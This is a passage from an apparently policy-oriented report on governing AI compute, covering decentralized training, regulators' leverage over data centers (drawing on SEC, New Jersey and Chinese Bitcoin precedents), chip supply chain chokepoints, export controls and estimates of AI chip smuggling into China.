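The 2026 results don't show that pace continuing. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest runs of 2025. The Pluralis run in July used about one-eighteenth as much.

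Finding enough chips is probably a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, because developers haven't yet combined all the available ways to save bandwidth. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates proteins. At its peak, its members' computers could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a leading model of 2023, although they would have run less efficiently on AI training. Bitcoin, which pays its contributors, has attracted mining machines and buildings worth about $30 billion, enough to buy a gigawatt AI site, but the machines can't train AI models. Epoch AI concludes that networks that train AI over the internet could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

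Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts its parameters according to which attempts succeeded. Most of the work is producing the attempts, which separate machines can do with little communication. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines in this way to further train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues note that the result, INTELLECT-2, seemed to do worse than the original model, though nobody knows whether the training method was the cause.

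### What regulators could still watch

Spreading training across several sites changes little about who can train a leading model. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, say in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that only around a dozen companies own data centers that can supply enough compute, even when they combine sites. The smallest site in the 10 GW example still has 300 MW, at least twelve times as much as a traditional data center. Its chips could perform about 5 × 10^20 operations a second, five times the reporting threshold for clusters in President Biden's order. Linking the sites also requires construction work that is hard to miss. However, regulators would need to consider a company's total compute, not just its largest building.

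Spreading training across sites could make a run harder to stop. If a run spans several countries, as in the RAND proposal, each government controls only the sites in its territory. With methods like Decoupled DiLoCo, closing one site would slow the training but not end it. The company in charge, and therefore the government with authority over it, could still stop the whole run.

AI training over the internet may eventually have nobody in charge. Kryś and colleagues worry about networks in which participants coordinate directly and no one can switch the model off, though no project had reached that point when they wrote in 2025. Covenant-72B still depended on a validator and a commercial storage service.

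For now, the problem is confined to smaller models. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation in the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a network the size of Folding@home at its peak could pass that threshold in a couple of months. Regulators who watch only large data centers may therefore miss some runs below about 10^25 FLOP, and that limit will rise if the networks grow. Controls on chip exports would still matter, since the leading developers need far more chips than volunteers are likely to gather.

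Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene at all if models from these smaller runs stay well behind the leading ones and defenses against misuse improve in the meantime. They also point out that training over the internet could make AI less dependent on a few companies and let people contribute private data, such as records from their cars, without handing it over.

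## What happened when governments regulated digital industries through their buildings?

The largest AI training runs happen in buildings that governments can find, but this helps governments control the work only if it can't easily move elsewhere. Governments have already tried to regulate other digital industries through their buildings. US regulators have succeeded in controlling what stock exchanges charge for connections to their data centers. New Jersey proposed a tax on the trades processed in those data centers, then gave up. China banned Bitcoin mining, which drove much of it abroad but didn't end it at home.

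### The pole at Mahwah

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires US stock exchanges to get the SEC's approval for their rules, including their fees. The fees must be reasonable and must not restrict competition without good cause. The act also covers an exchange's "facilities", which include its premises, its property, and any system of communication to or from the exchange that it maintains or consents to. The act gives the example of the ticker, which used to print share prices on paper tape. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began selling co-location at Mahwah in 2010, and the SEC has regulated the service as a facility from the start.

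The argument was about radio links. In January 2020, the five exchanges owned by Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) filed fees for two wireless services. One let a trading firm send orders and prices between its servers in Mahwah and those in Carteret, Secaucus or Markham, Ontario. The other carried the exchanges' price data to those places. The highest-capacity link to Carteret cost $45,000 a month. The exchanges said they had filed the fees only because the SEC's staff told them to.

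Competitors complained that ICE's wireless links to Carteret and Secaucus ended at a pole on the grounds of the Mahwah data center, which no other seller of wireless links could use. Rivals such as McKay Brothers had to use a public pole 700 feet (about 213 meters) farther from the servers. Signals from both poles traveled the rest of the way through fiber, where light is slower than in air. Crossing the extra 213 meters by fiber instead of air takes about a third of a microsecond longer. That is a small fraction of the typical winning margin in London, but ICE's customers would have had the advantage on every message, and rivals had no way to match it.

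The exchanges agreed to give up the advantage by using a longer cable. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC, NYSE American LLC* (2020), the order that approved the fees, sets out the rule:

fiber from the private pole ≥ fiber from the nearest public pole + any extra distance through the air from the public pole

If the public pole needs 400 meters of fiber to reach the servers' part of the building and is 50 meters farther from Carteret than the private pole, the private pole must have at least 450 meters of fiber. The rule applies to the Mahwah data center "or its successor", so the exchanges couldn't avoid it by moving.

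ICE still denied that the SEC had any authority over the links, and sued. It argued that a sister company of the exchanges sold the links, and that an outside firm owned much of the radio network. Each link only joined two servers belonging to the same customer, who needed a separate connection to reach the matching engine. If the SEC could regulate such a link, ICE said, it could regulate any telephone company or courier that a broker used.

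A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected these arguments in January 2022 in *Intercontinental Exchange, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. It reasoned that nobody would pay up to $45,000 a month for such a link except to trade, and that customers always bought the last connection to the matching engine as well. Unlike a courier, these links could not exist without the exchange's permission. The judges also refused to treat the sister company as a separate business, because an exchange could then avoid oversight by moving a service to another subsidiary and use its control of the site to favor that subsidiary. ICE objected that oversight would make it harder for the company to compete, but the court held that Congress had already settled this when it wrote the definition.

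SEC commissioner Hester Peirce voted to approve the fees but doubted that the links were facilities. In *Statement on Order Approving a Wireless Fee Schedule*, Peirce questioned whether belonging to the same corporate group was enough to make a company part of an exchange. A sister company might deal with the exchange on ordinary commercial terms and offer much the same service as its independent rivals, yet have to ask permission to change its prices. Peirce also objected that the SEC had never properly explained what a facility was, and that its staff often decided the question without publishing any analysis, which left the agency free to set the limits of its own power.

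Peirce cited a narrower test that the trading firm Citadel Securities had suggested. Under this test, the SEC's authority would end once the exchanges gave every qualified firm equal access to the pole, so the SEC would regulate the scarce location and leave the radio network to competition. This would have dealt with the actual complaint and been easier to apply than a test based on corporate ties. The court left open the question of unaffiliated companies.

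The SEC's authority was effective because a firm that wants to compete on speed at the NYSE has to keep a server in Mahwah, and because a law already covered the exchange wherever its computers were. The SEC didn't need power over the building, which the exchanges don't own.

### New Jersey's tax on trades

New Jersey had no such authority over the exchanges, only over what they did inside the state. In July 2020, with the pandemic draining the state's budget, Assemblyman John McKeon introduced *Assembly, No. 4402* (New Jersey Legislature, 2020). It would have imposed a tax of a quarter of a cent per transaction on any firm that processed at least 10,000 financial transactions a year through "electronic infrastructure located in this State".

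On September 11, the NYSE said it would test its ability to operate outside New Jersey (Sherman 2020, *NYSE Exchanges to Prepare for Potential Data Center Move From New Jersey*). Five days later, Governor Phil Murphy and legislative leaders dropped the proposed tax on stock trades from their budget deal, which raised taxes on millionaires instead (Wildstein 2020, *N.J. won't push for tax on stock trades*). Murphy continued to call the tax a good idea, according to ASPPA, an association of pension professionals.

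The exchanges went ahead with their tests. On September 26, all 16 US stock exchanges simulated a trading day from their backup sites. From September 28 to October 2, the NYSE ran its smallest exchange, NYSE Chicago, from its backup site with real trades. Nasdaq did the same with its small PSX exchange in the last week of October, then brought it back to Carteret on November 2, according to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association.

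An exchange that left New Jersey alone would have separated its customers from the other markets where they offset their risks. But all 16 exchanges kept their backup systems in the same Chicago building, so they could have left together. McCrank (2020) reported for Reuters in *U.S. market could benefit if exchanges exit New Jersey in tax spat* that some in the industry even welcomed the idea. Putting every matching engine in one building would have greatly reduced latency arbitrage between exchanges, and market makers could have safely offered to trade more shares at better prices. Firms that had paid for fast links between the New Jersey sites, and the owners of the buildings there, would have borne most of the cost.

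McKeon tried to rescue the tax by cutting the rate to a hundredth of a cent and limiting it to two years. At a hearing on October 19, state officials forecast that it would raise $500 million a year, according to Bloomberg's *NYSE threatens to move out of New Jersey* (2020). That implies 5 trillion taxable transactions a year, or about 20 billion each trading day. At the original rate, the tax on that many transactions would have been $12.5 billion a year, more than twice the estimated worldwide profit from latency arbitrage in shares. The exchanges would have had good reason to leave before paying that much, and they had working computers in Chicago to move to.

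Industry witnesses still opposed the lower rate. An ICE executive told the hearing that being near New York City no longer mattered in electronic trading. New Jersey 101.5's *Stock trade tax scaled back but still opposed by finance industry* reported that the NYSE might move to Texas, and that James Angel, the finance professor who had warned against banning co-location, expected New Jersey to lose money overall.

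The tax has never become law. The Senate version never left committee and died in January 2022, according to BillTrack50's *NJ S2902* (2020). Lawmakers reintroduced it that month and again in 2024. McKeon, now a senator, is sponsoring the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 2284* (2026), which restores the quarter-cent rate. The legislature referred it to the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2026.

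Nobody knows whether the exchanges would have left. Their live tests lasted a week each and involved only tiny exchanges, and the budget deal may have made the tax unnecessary for that year. New York ended its own tax on share trades in 1981 because of fears that the NYSE would leave Manhattan, according to a critic of the New Jersey plan quoted in The Bond Buyer's *New Jersey plan to tax stock trades could hamper state's financial sector*.

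Texas has since tried to attract the business. In November 2025, its voters approved a constitutional ban on new taxes on securities trades, as The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas Proposition 6 results* (2025) traced the measure to taxes that other states had proposed during the pandemic. Yet the Texas Stock Exchange opened the following summer with its matching engine in Secaucus, where McKeon's tax would apply. It evidently valued being near the other exchanges more than protection from a tax that might never pass.

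The exchanges need to be near one another, but they don't need to be in New Jersey. A state that wants to tax them is therefore in a weak position, because they could all avoid the tax by moving to Illinois. A federal tax on the same trades would still have applied there.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to solve numerical puzzles by guessing answers on specialized machines. The winner adds the next batch of payments to Bitcoin's public record and receives new bitcoins. A miner's income depends on its share of the world's hashrate, which is the number of guesses that all the machines make each second. A guess is worth the same in Sichuan as in Texas, so miners went wherever electricity was cheap.

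Many Chinese miners were used to moving their machines each year from Xinjiang in the north to Sichuan in the south for the rainy season, when hydropower was plentiful. In 2020, Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. These figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and appear in Rauchs (2021), *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*. The center collects location data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools in its first sample had about 37% of the world's hashrate.

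In June 2021, the Chinese government banned mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation. The Cambridge data show how the shares changed.

| Share of the world's hashrate | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46.0% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

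China's share was already falling before the ban, so the ban caused only part of the shift, but that part was sudden. The world's hashrate fell by 38% in June, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021). Switching off China's machines raises every other country's share, even if those countries mine no more than before. But mining in the United States also grew, from 26 to 43 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) a second between June and August, and some of the new machines there had probably come from China. By late December, the world's hashrate had almost returned to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a new record.

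Bitcoin mining in China probably never fell to zero. China's reported share of the world total jumped from nothing in August 2021 to 22.3% in September, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) points out that nobody could have built hidden sites on that scale in a month. More likely, many miners never stopped. They hid their location with foreign proxy servers, which make internet traffic seem to come from somewhere else, and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. The figures for Germany and Ireland fit this account. Their combined share fell from 9.2% in August to 5.0% in January, and the Centre knew of no significant mining in either country.

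Mining has continued in China. Small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid helped miners hide. More recently, miners have taken advantage of cheap power and a data center boom in some provinces, according to a Reuters report reprinted by GulfBase (2025). Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) puts China third, with 12.2% of global hashrate, behind the United States and Russia. The research firm CryptoQuant put China's share at 15% to 20% in late 2025, according to Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025).

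Hashrate Index estimates that Chinese miners now make about 115 exahashes (quintillion guesses) a second. The Cambridge data imply roughly 70 in early 2021, so miners in China may be making more guesses than before the ban. They may still use less electricity, because newer machines make many more guesses with the same amount of power.

China's ban cut the country's share of Bitcoin mining by more than half, but it did almost nothing to reduce mining worldwide and may have made it dirtier. The Cambridge center cites a 2022 study in *Joule* that found Bitcoin's environmental footprint had worsened, presumably because miners lost access to Sichuan's hydropower.

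Kazakhstan, which gained from the ban, didn't keep the industry for long. The new mines strained its grid, and after repeated power cuts the government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones. A week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 also interrupted mining. By the third quarter of 2026, Kazakhstan was no longer among the eight largest mining countries.

### Could AI data centers leave?

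| Case | Cost of moving | Who has authority | Value of the activity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firms at Mahwah | High, because a firm that leaves loses the race | A national regulator with power over the exchange itself | Low unless the exchange moves too |
| Exchanges in New Jersey | Modest if they all go together | One state among 50 | About the same |
| Bitcoin miners in China | Low, because machines are easy to ship | A national government, but only inside its borders | The same |
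| AI data centers | High for a finished site, low for one that is only planned | States, national governments and the owners' home countries | Usually about the same |

Like Bitcoin mining, most AI computing is worth nearly as much in one place as in another, but it is harder to move. An AI company can ship its chips, but it also needs a new site with a great deal of electricity and liquid cooling, and waiting for one is expensive. A government therefore has far more leverage over a site that is already running than over one that a developer hasn't started.

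That power also fades, because owners replace their chips every few years, and an owner who dislikes the local rules can put the next generation somewhere else. But the old site would probably find another user. Bitcoin miners and AI companies now compete for the same substations, according to *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026), and Hashrate Index notes that land and power connections stay in place while their use changes. Because power connections are scarce, places that have them have more bargaining power over AI companies than China had over miners.

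A single US state that imposed expensive rules on AI data centers would still be in much the same position as New Jersey in 2020, since developers could build in the next state. Some states may not mind losing them. In June 2026, a New Jersey Assembly committee approved a bill to repeal $250 million in unused tax incentives for AI data centers (Seewald, 2026, *Assembly panel approves returning AI data centers tax credits*).

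The US government is in a much stronger position than a country that hosts data centers for foreign companies. The host country can close the sites on its territory, but it loses its authority over the owners when they leave. The American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and they would remain under American law if they built their next sites in Finland or the UAE. But to use that authority as the SEC did, the US government would need a law that covers AI developers as broadly as the 1934 act covers exchanges.

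## How much control does the making of AI chips give, and for how long?

Wherever a developer puts its next data center, nearly all the best chips depend on the same few companies, which can't keep up with demand. In 2024 and 2025, the most common limit on AI's growth was electricity, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2026, chip production became the tighter limit. Where a company builds still depends largely on power, but the supply of chips limits how much AI compute the world can add in a year.

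### Five stages on the way to a chip

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data and supply it to them quickly. Making a chip takes a company to design it, a lithography machine to print the circuits, a factory to produce the logic dies, another to produce the memory, and a packaging line to join them.

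| Stage | Main suppliers | Current share | How long a rival would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | All of them | China: until the late 2030s, by one forecast |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | About 90% of the most advanced chips | Two to four years per factory, for a company that can buy ASML's machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% | China: beyond 2030 to match their volume |
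| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Nearly every major AI chip | Perhaps three years to add a lot of capacity |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google | Nvidia: a little over half of new AI compute | Several rivals already sell or use their own |

A lithography machine uses light and a patterned mask to print circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints the finest patterns. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML, which makes them, relies on about 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use EUV for commercial production until 2019. The late-2030s forecast for China is based on that history. One company's experience is weak evidence, and China could be faster because it can copy many of ASML's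 choices, but it also has to replace suppliers that ASML could buy from.

China's progress so far is consistent with a long wait for its own EUV machines. In October 2026, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Its output is 15 watts, while commercial machines need several hundred (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The light source is only one part of the machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that experts doubted China could build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicizes prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

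China is closer to making its own machines for an older technology, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which focuses light through a layer of water. By printing one layer in several passes, a factory can use these machines to make chips of the 7-nanometer generation, which TSMC first produced in 2018. ASML has 98.7% of this market too. Low and colleagues expected Chinese immersion machines to reach large-scale use in the mid-2030s. About a month later, The Information reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun mass production and would deliver its first machines in 2026, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day.

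The forecast may still turn out to be right, because it concerned large-scale use. China is making about five of these machines a year and ASML about 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, and at five a year its own industry would need about 36 years to make that many. Production will presumably speed up, and even a few machines let Chinese engineers look for faults in real factories, which is a slow part of the work.

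At the next stage, contract chipmaking, TSMC had a record 72.5% of world revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9% and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at 5.4%. Those shares include simple chips for cars and appliances, so SMIC's share is a poor measure of its position in AI chips. TSMC's best process for AI chips in 2026 fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 113 million for SMIC's best.

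TSMC can't respond quickly to the shortage. Customers have booked its newest production lines through 2028, and they had reserved all the output of its fourth Arizona factory before construction began. TSMC and the big memory makers made the shortage worse by spending less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. They were cautious because customers had double-booked orders during the pandemic and then canceled. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, admitted he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real.

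Memory makers have even more reason to be careful, because booms and busts reduced them from more than 20 significant companies in the 1990s to three. The HBM shares in the table are Counterpoint Research's figures for the second quarter of 2026, reported in Korean in Park (2026), *Samsung's HBM share jumps from 21% to 33%*. Samsung gained those 12 percentage points in three months, and by the third quarter it may have overtaken SK Hynix, according to a bank's estimate in Kwon (2026), *Samsung expected to pass SK Hynix in HBM revenue*. So the leader can change within a year, but all three makers are based in South Korea or the United States. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had 9% of global revenue from DRAM, the broader category that includes HBM, in the third quarter, according to ifeng's *Global DRAM revenue soars 369%* (2026). Its HBM is about two generations behind.

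Packaging and design are easier to enter. Limited capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology, was the main obstacle to making more AI chips in 2023, but TSMC has since expanded that capacity enough that memory and logic are scarcer. Even so, analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because Google couldn't get enough packaging.

Nvidia no longer dominates chip design as completely as it did in early 2024. Epoch AI expects it to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. All manufacturers together had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in total capacity at about 3.3-fold a year. If that continues, the industry will add roughly 40 to 46 million in 2026, a little over half of them from Nvidia. Google and others design their own chips, but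 they depend on much the same factories as Nvidia, so competition in design does little to weaken the chokepoints earlier in the supply chain.

### Rare earths and helium

Other countries have some of the leverage. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in products such as the strong magnets in chipmaking machines. In April 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven of them. In October it announced much broader rules, which would have covered foreign products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review for advanced chips. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States did the same with a new rule that extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The threat had some force because, although rare earths can be mined and refined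 elsewhere, new refineries take years to build.

Chipmaking also depends on helium, whose supply can fail without anyone withholding it on purpose. Chip factories use the gas to cool wafers and flush out chambers, and for some steps they have no good substitute. Liquid helium slowly boils away, so factories can't build up large reserves. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply, as a by-product of natural gas, until the war in Iran disrupted its exports in 2026. South Korea, home of the two biggest HBM makers, had bought much of its helium from Qatar.

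### How a monopoly becomes leverage

Governments can use a monopoly only if they have authority over the monopolist. ASML needs a license from the Dutch government to sell advanced machines abroad. In 2019, the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and no EUV machine has entered China since. For TSMC, the United States relies on a rule that covers goods made in foreign factories with American technology or equipment. Every leading chip factory uses American equipment, so the United States can forbid a Taiwanese company from making chips for a Chinese one.

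The main US restrictions on AI chips, introduced in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, as well as equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections but almost the same computing speed. A year later, the US government rewrote the limits to cover those versions, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024, the government also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks from abroad, enough for one to two million Huawei chips.

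In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its AI diffusion framework let 18 close allies buy chips freely, kept China and other adversaries almost entirely cut off, and limited how many chips most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel, could import. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, saying it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries.

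US policy toward China then loosened. The government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In January 2026, it agreed to consider sales of a much better chip, the H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more memory, which makes it roughly twice as fast as Huawei's best chip of 2026. Exporters have to certify that the sales won't reduce supply to American customers. CNAS doubts that any company can honestly certify this, because the H200 needs the same scarce wafers, memory and packaging as newer chips. In March, with sales to China stalled, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity from the H200 to a newer chip that OpenAI and Google had ordered.

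Some members of Congress want to tighten the rules again. The MATCH Act would stop China from buying the immersion DUV machines it can still import legally, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to verify the location of exported chips. In early December 2026, lawmakers were also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun. CNAS has proposed selling HBM only to approved chip designers, which should be relatively easy to enforce because only a handful of companies buy raw HBM.

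Finance has nothing like this monopoly on an input. The closest equivalent is the supply of reconfigurable chips for high-speed trading, most of which come from two companies. If a government withheld those chips, different firms would win the races to trade first, but exchanges would keep matching orders on ordinary servers. The SEC regulated access to Mahwah through the exchange, without having to control anyone's supply of equipment.

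Export controls also apply only to foreign buyers. An American company that buys chips for a data center in Texas needs no export license, and American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The US government could in principle make domestic sales conditional on following safety rules, but the laws behind the export controls don't do this.

### What China can make for itself

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye examined one of China's largest AI sites, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). They counted cooling equipment in satellite images and found four buildings that could support 286 MW of computing equipment. In one image, the cooling fans' blades left colored ghost images, a sign that they were turning. Three of the buildings seemed to be running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000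 older ones.

Horinger's computing capacity amounts to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. Cottier and Bye put this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but it is closer to 5.5% of the nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI now lists for Colossus 2. Horinger's four buildings can draw almost a quarter as much power as Colossus 2, so Huawei's chips appear to need about three times as much electricity for the same computation. American developers struggle to find power for their chips, while China has plenty of power but too few good chips.

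According to a report described in James (2026), *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, the Chinese AI developer Z.ai has finished a much larger data center, a 1 GW site that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched part of it on. If its chips were like Horinger's, filling it would take roughly half a million of them. Huawei had sold only about 900,000 of the 910C by March 2026, so the building may be ready long before there are enough chips to fill it.

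Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main limit on Huawei's production is its supply of memory.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
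| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Logic dies are less of a problem. SMIC could produce about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, by a conservative estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Huawei would need at most 20,000 to make millions of dies a month. But the stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at about 1% of Nvidia's or less through 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts, the amount of usable HBM each company gets and the computing speed it pairs with each gigabyte:

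2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the speed per gigabyte ≈ 200 times the output

2028: 11 times the memory × 9 times the speed per gigabyte ≈ 100 times the output

China is likely to close much of the memory gap, but by then Nvidia's newer chips will do far more with each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would still be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

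Other estimates differ, but not by enough to change the conclusion. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* expected China to make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, which is still under 3% of Nvidia's output. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic performance but not memory speed, which often matters more for inference. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei does better at connecting chips, and plans systems that link 8,192 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Its software is weaker, though. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it had to go back to Nvidia's, even with Huawei's engineers helping.

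### Better algorithms

A developer with fewer chips can still reach a given level of ability later, because algorithms improve. If the compute needed for that level halves every eight months, as in the estimate cited by BlueDot Impact, a rough formula gives the delay:

delay = 8 months × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

The logarithm is the number of times the compute requirement has to halve before the follower has enough compute to meet it. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, which gives a delay of about 22 months. If China had only a hundredth as much as the United States, the delay would be about four and a half years. Both figures assume that the follower's own compute never grows and that it has to wait for better algorithms. In practice, the follower would add chips, copy published methods and rent compute abroad, so the real delay should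 be shorter.

Chip controls can stop a determined country from being the first to gain a particular ability, but they can't keep that ability from it for good. The leader stays ahead because it benefits from the same algorithms and has more chips to run them on. New algorithms that need less memory speed would help Huawei, for instance, but they would help Nvidia's customers too. More efficient algorithms haven't made chips less valuable so far. In 2026, CNAS found that renting an H100, a chip first sold in 2022, cost more than it had several years earlier.

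### Delay or a faster rival?

Supporters argue that export controls delay China and let the United States set conditions on everyone else. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, makes this case using the companies' own plans, from which it calculates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. It notes that Huawei's chip for 2026 was due to be weaker than its predecessor. The shortage of manufacturing capacity strengthens the argument, because each H200 that goes to China uses capacity that could have made a chip for an American or allied customer.

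Opponents reply that controls push China to build a supply chain that nobody else can restrict. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, has said that restrictions forced the company to develop its own, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Allied suppliers such as ASML and South Korea's memory makers also lose sales in China when Washington widens the restrictions, and they could lose those customers for good if Chinese companies eventually make good substitutes.

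CNAS answers that Beijing was already spending billions on chips and would have continued whatever Washington sold it. This is probably right about the government, which set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. It is less convincing about Chinese companies, which tend to choose Nvidia when they can get it. Taking that choice away gave Huawei customers, who help it improve its software by finding faults. Huawei now has more orders than it can fill. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese buyers wanted all of them. For now, that weakens the common argument that refusing to sell to China would let Huawei take over markets in other countries.

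The two sides disagree partly about timing. If the most important decisions about AI come before about 2030, a delay of several years is very valuable, and a Chinese EUV machine in the late 2030s would come too late to matter. If they come later, the United States may have used up its advantage by then. The MATCH Act involves the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. It would slow SMIC's expansion, but it would also leave Chinese factories little choice but to buy the machines from Shanghai and help improve them.

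## Can governments keep track of AI chips after they are sold?

Export controls delay China only if the chips that American companies sell to other countries stay there, and many don't. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

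### How many chips reach China

By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published in October 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives this figure without a source. It probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a middle estimate of 466,000 chips and a range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many of these chips are faster than the H100, so together they have about as much computing power as 660,000 H100s. That is roughly a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, and three-quarters of the compute Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

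Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China from both ends. On the sellers' side, it added up the cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that total comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that was passing them on to China, although the indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China. The next largest case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

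Nobody knows how much smuggling never comes to light. Epoch AI assumed that the known cases were between 10% and 80% of the total, with 25% as the middle value, partly because authorities detect about a quarter of tax evasion. The choice matters a great deal:

282,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 350,000

282,000 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 2.8 million

These sums are not adjusted for false allegations or for chips that never arrived. After adjustment, the middle estimate from the sellers' side was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

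On the buyers' side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed that 38 to 150 vendors each sold 200 to 12,000 chips in 2024, and got a middle estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Combining the estimates from both sides gave 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

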